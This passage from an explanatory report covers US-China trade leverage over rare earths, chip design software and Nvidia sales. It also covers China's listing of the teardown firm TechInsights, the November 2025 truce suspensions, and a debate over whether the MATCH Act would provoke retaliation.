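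The United States made concessions to restart shipments of rare earths. Ahmad and Wagner describe how it restricted China's access to chip design software in 2025, then lifted the restrictions less than two months later under a trade deal tied to rare earths. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that resuming Nvidia's sales to China was also necessary to restart the shipments.

China has also retaliated against those who study its chips. In October 2025 it put the teardown firm TechInsights on its "unreliable entity" list, according to Particle.news' *TechInsights Ties Huawei's Kirin 9030 to SMIC's N+3 Process*. If such measures make teardown firms more cautious, outsiders will know less about what SMIC can do.

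As part of a truce, Beijing in November 2025 suspended its October rules until November 10, 2026, and its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until November 27, 2026. Its April 2025 license requirements for rare earths stayed in force. Both sides have extended some other suspensions into January 2027, but it is less clear whether Beijing has formally extended those covering materials.

The MATCH Act could test the truce. ChinaTalk argues that a law from Congress might provoke less retaliation than a decision by the president, because American negotiators could truthfully say they couldn't repeal it. Congress restricted trade with the Soviet Union in 1974 against the administration's wishes, and ChinaTalk thinks relations suffered less than they would have if the administration had acted itself. But Beijing may not care who made the decision. The administration would also still decide how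 strictly to enforce the act, so China could gain by withholding rare earths until it got lenient enforcement.
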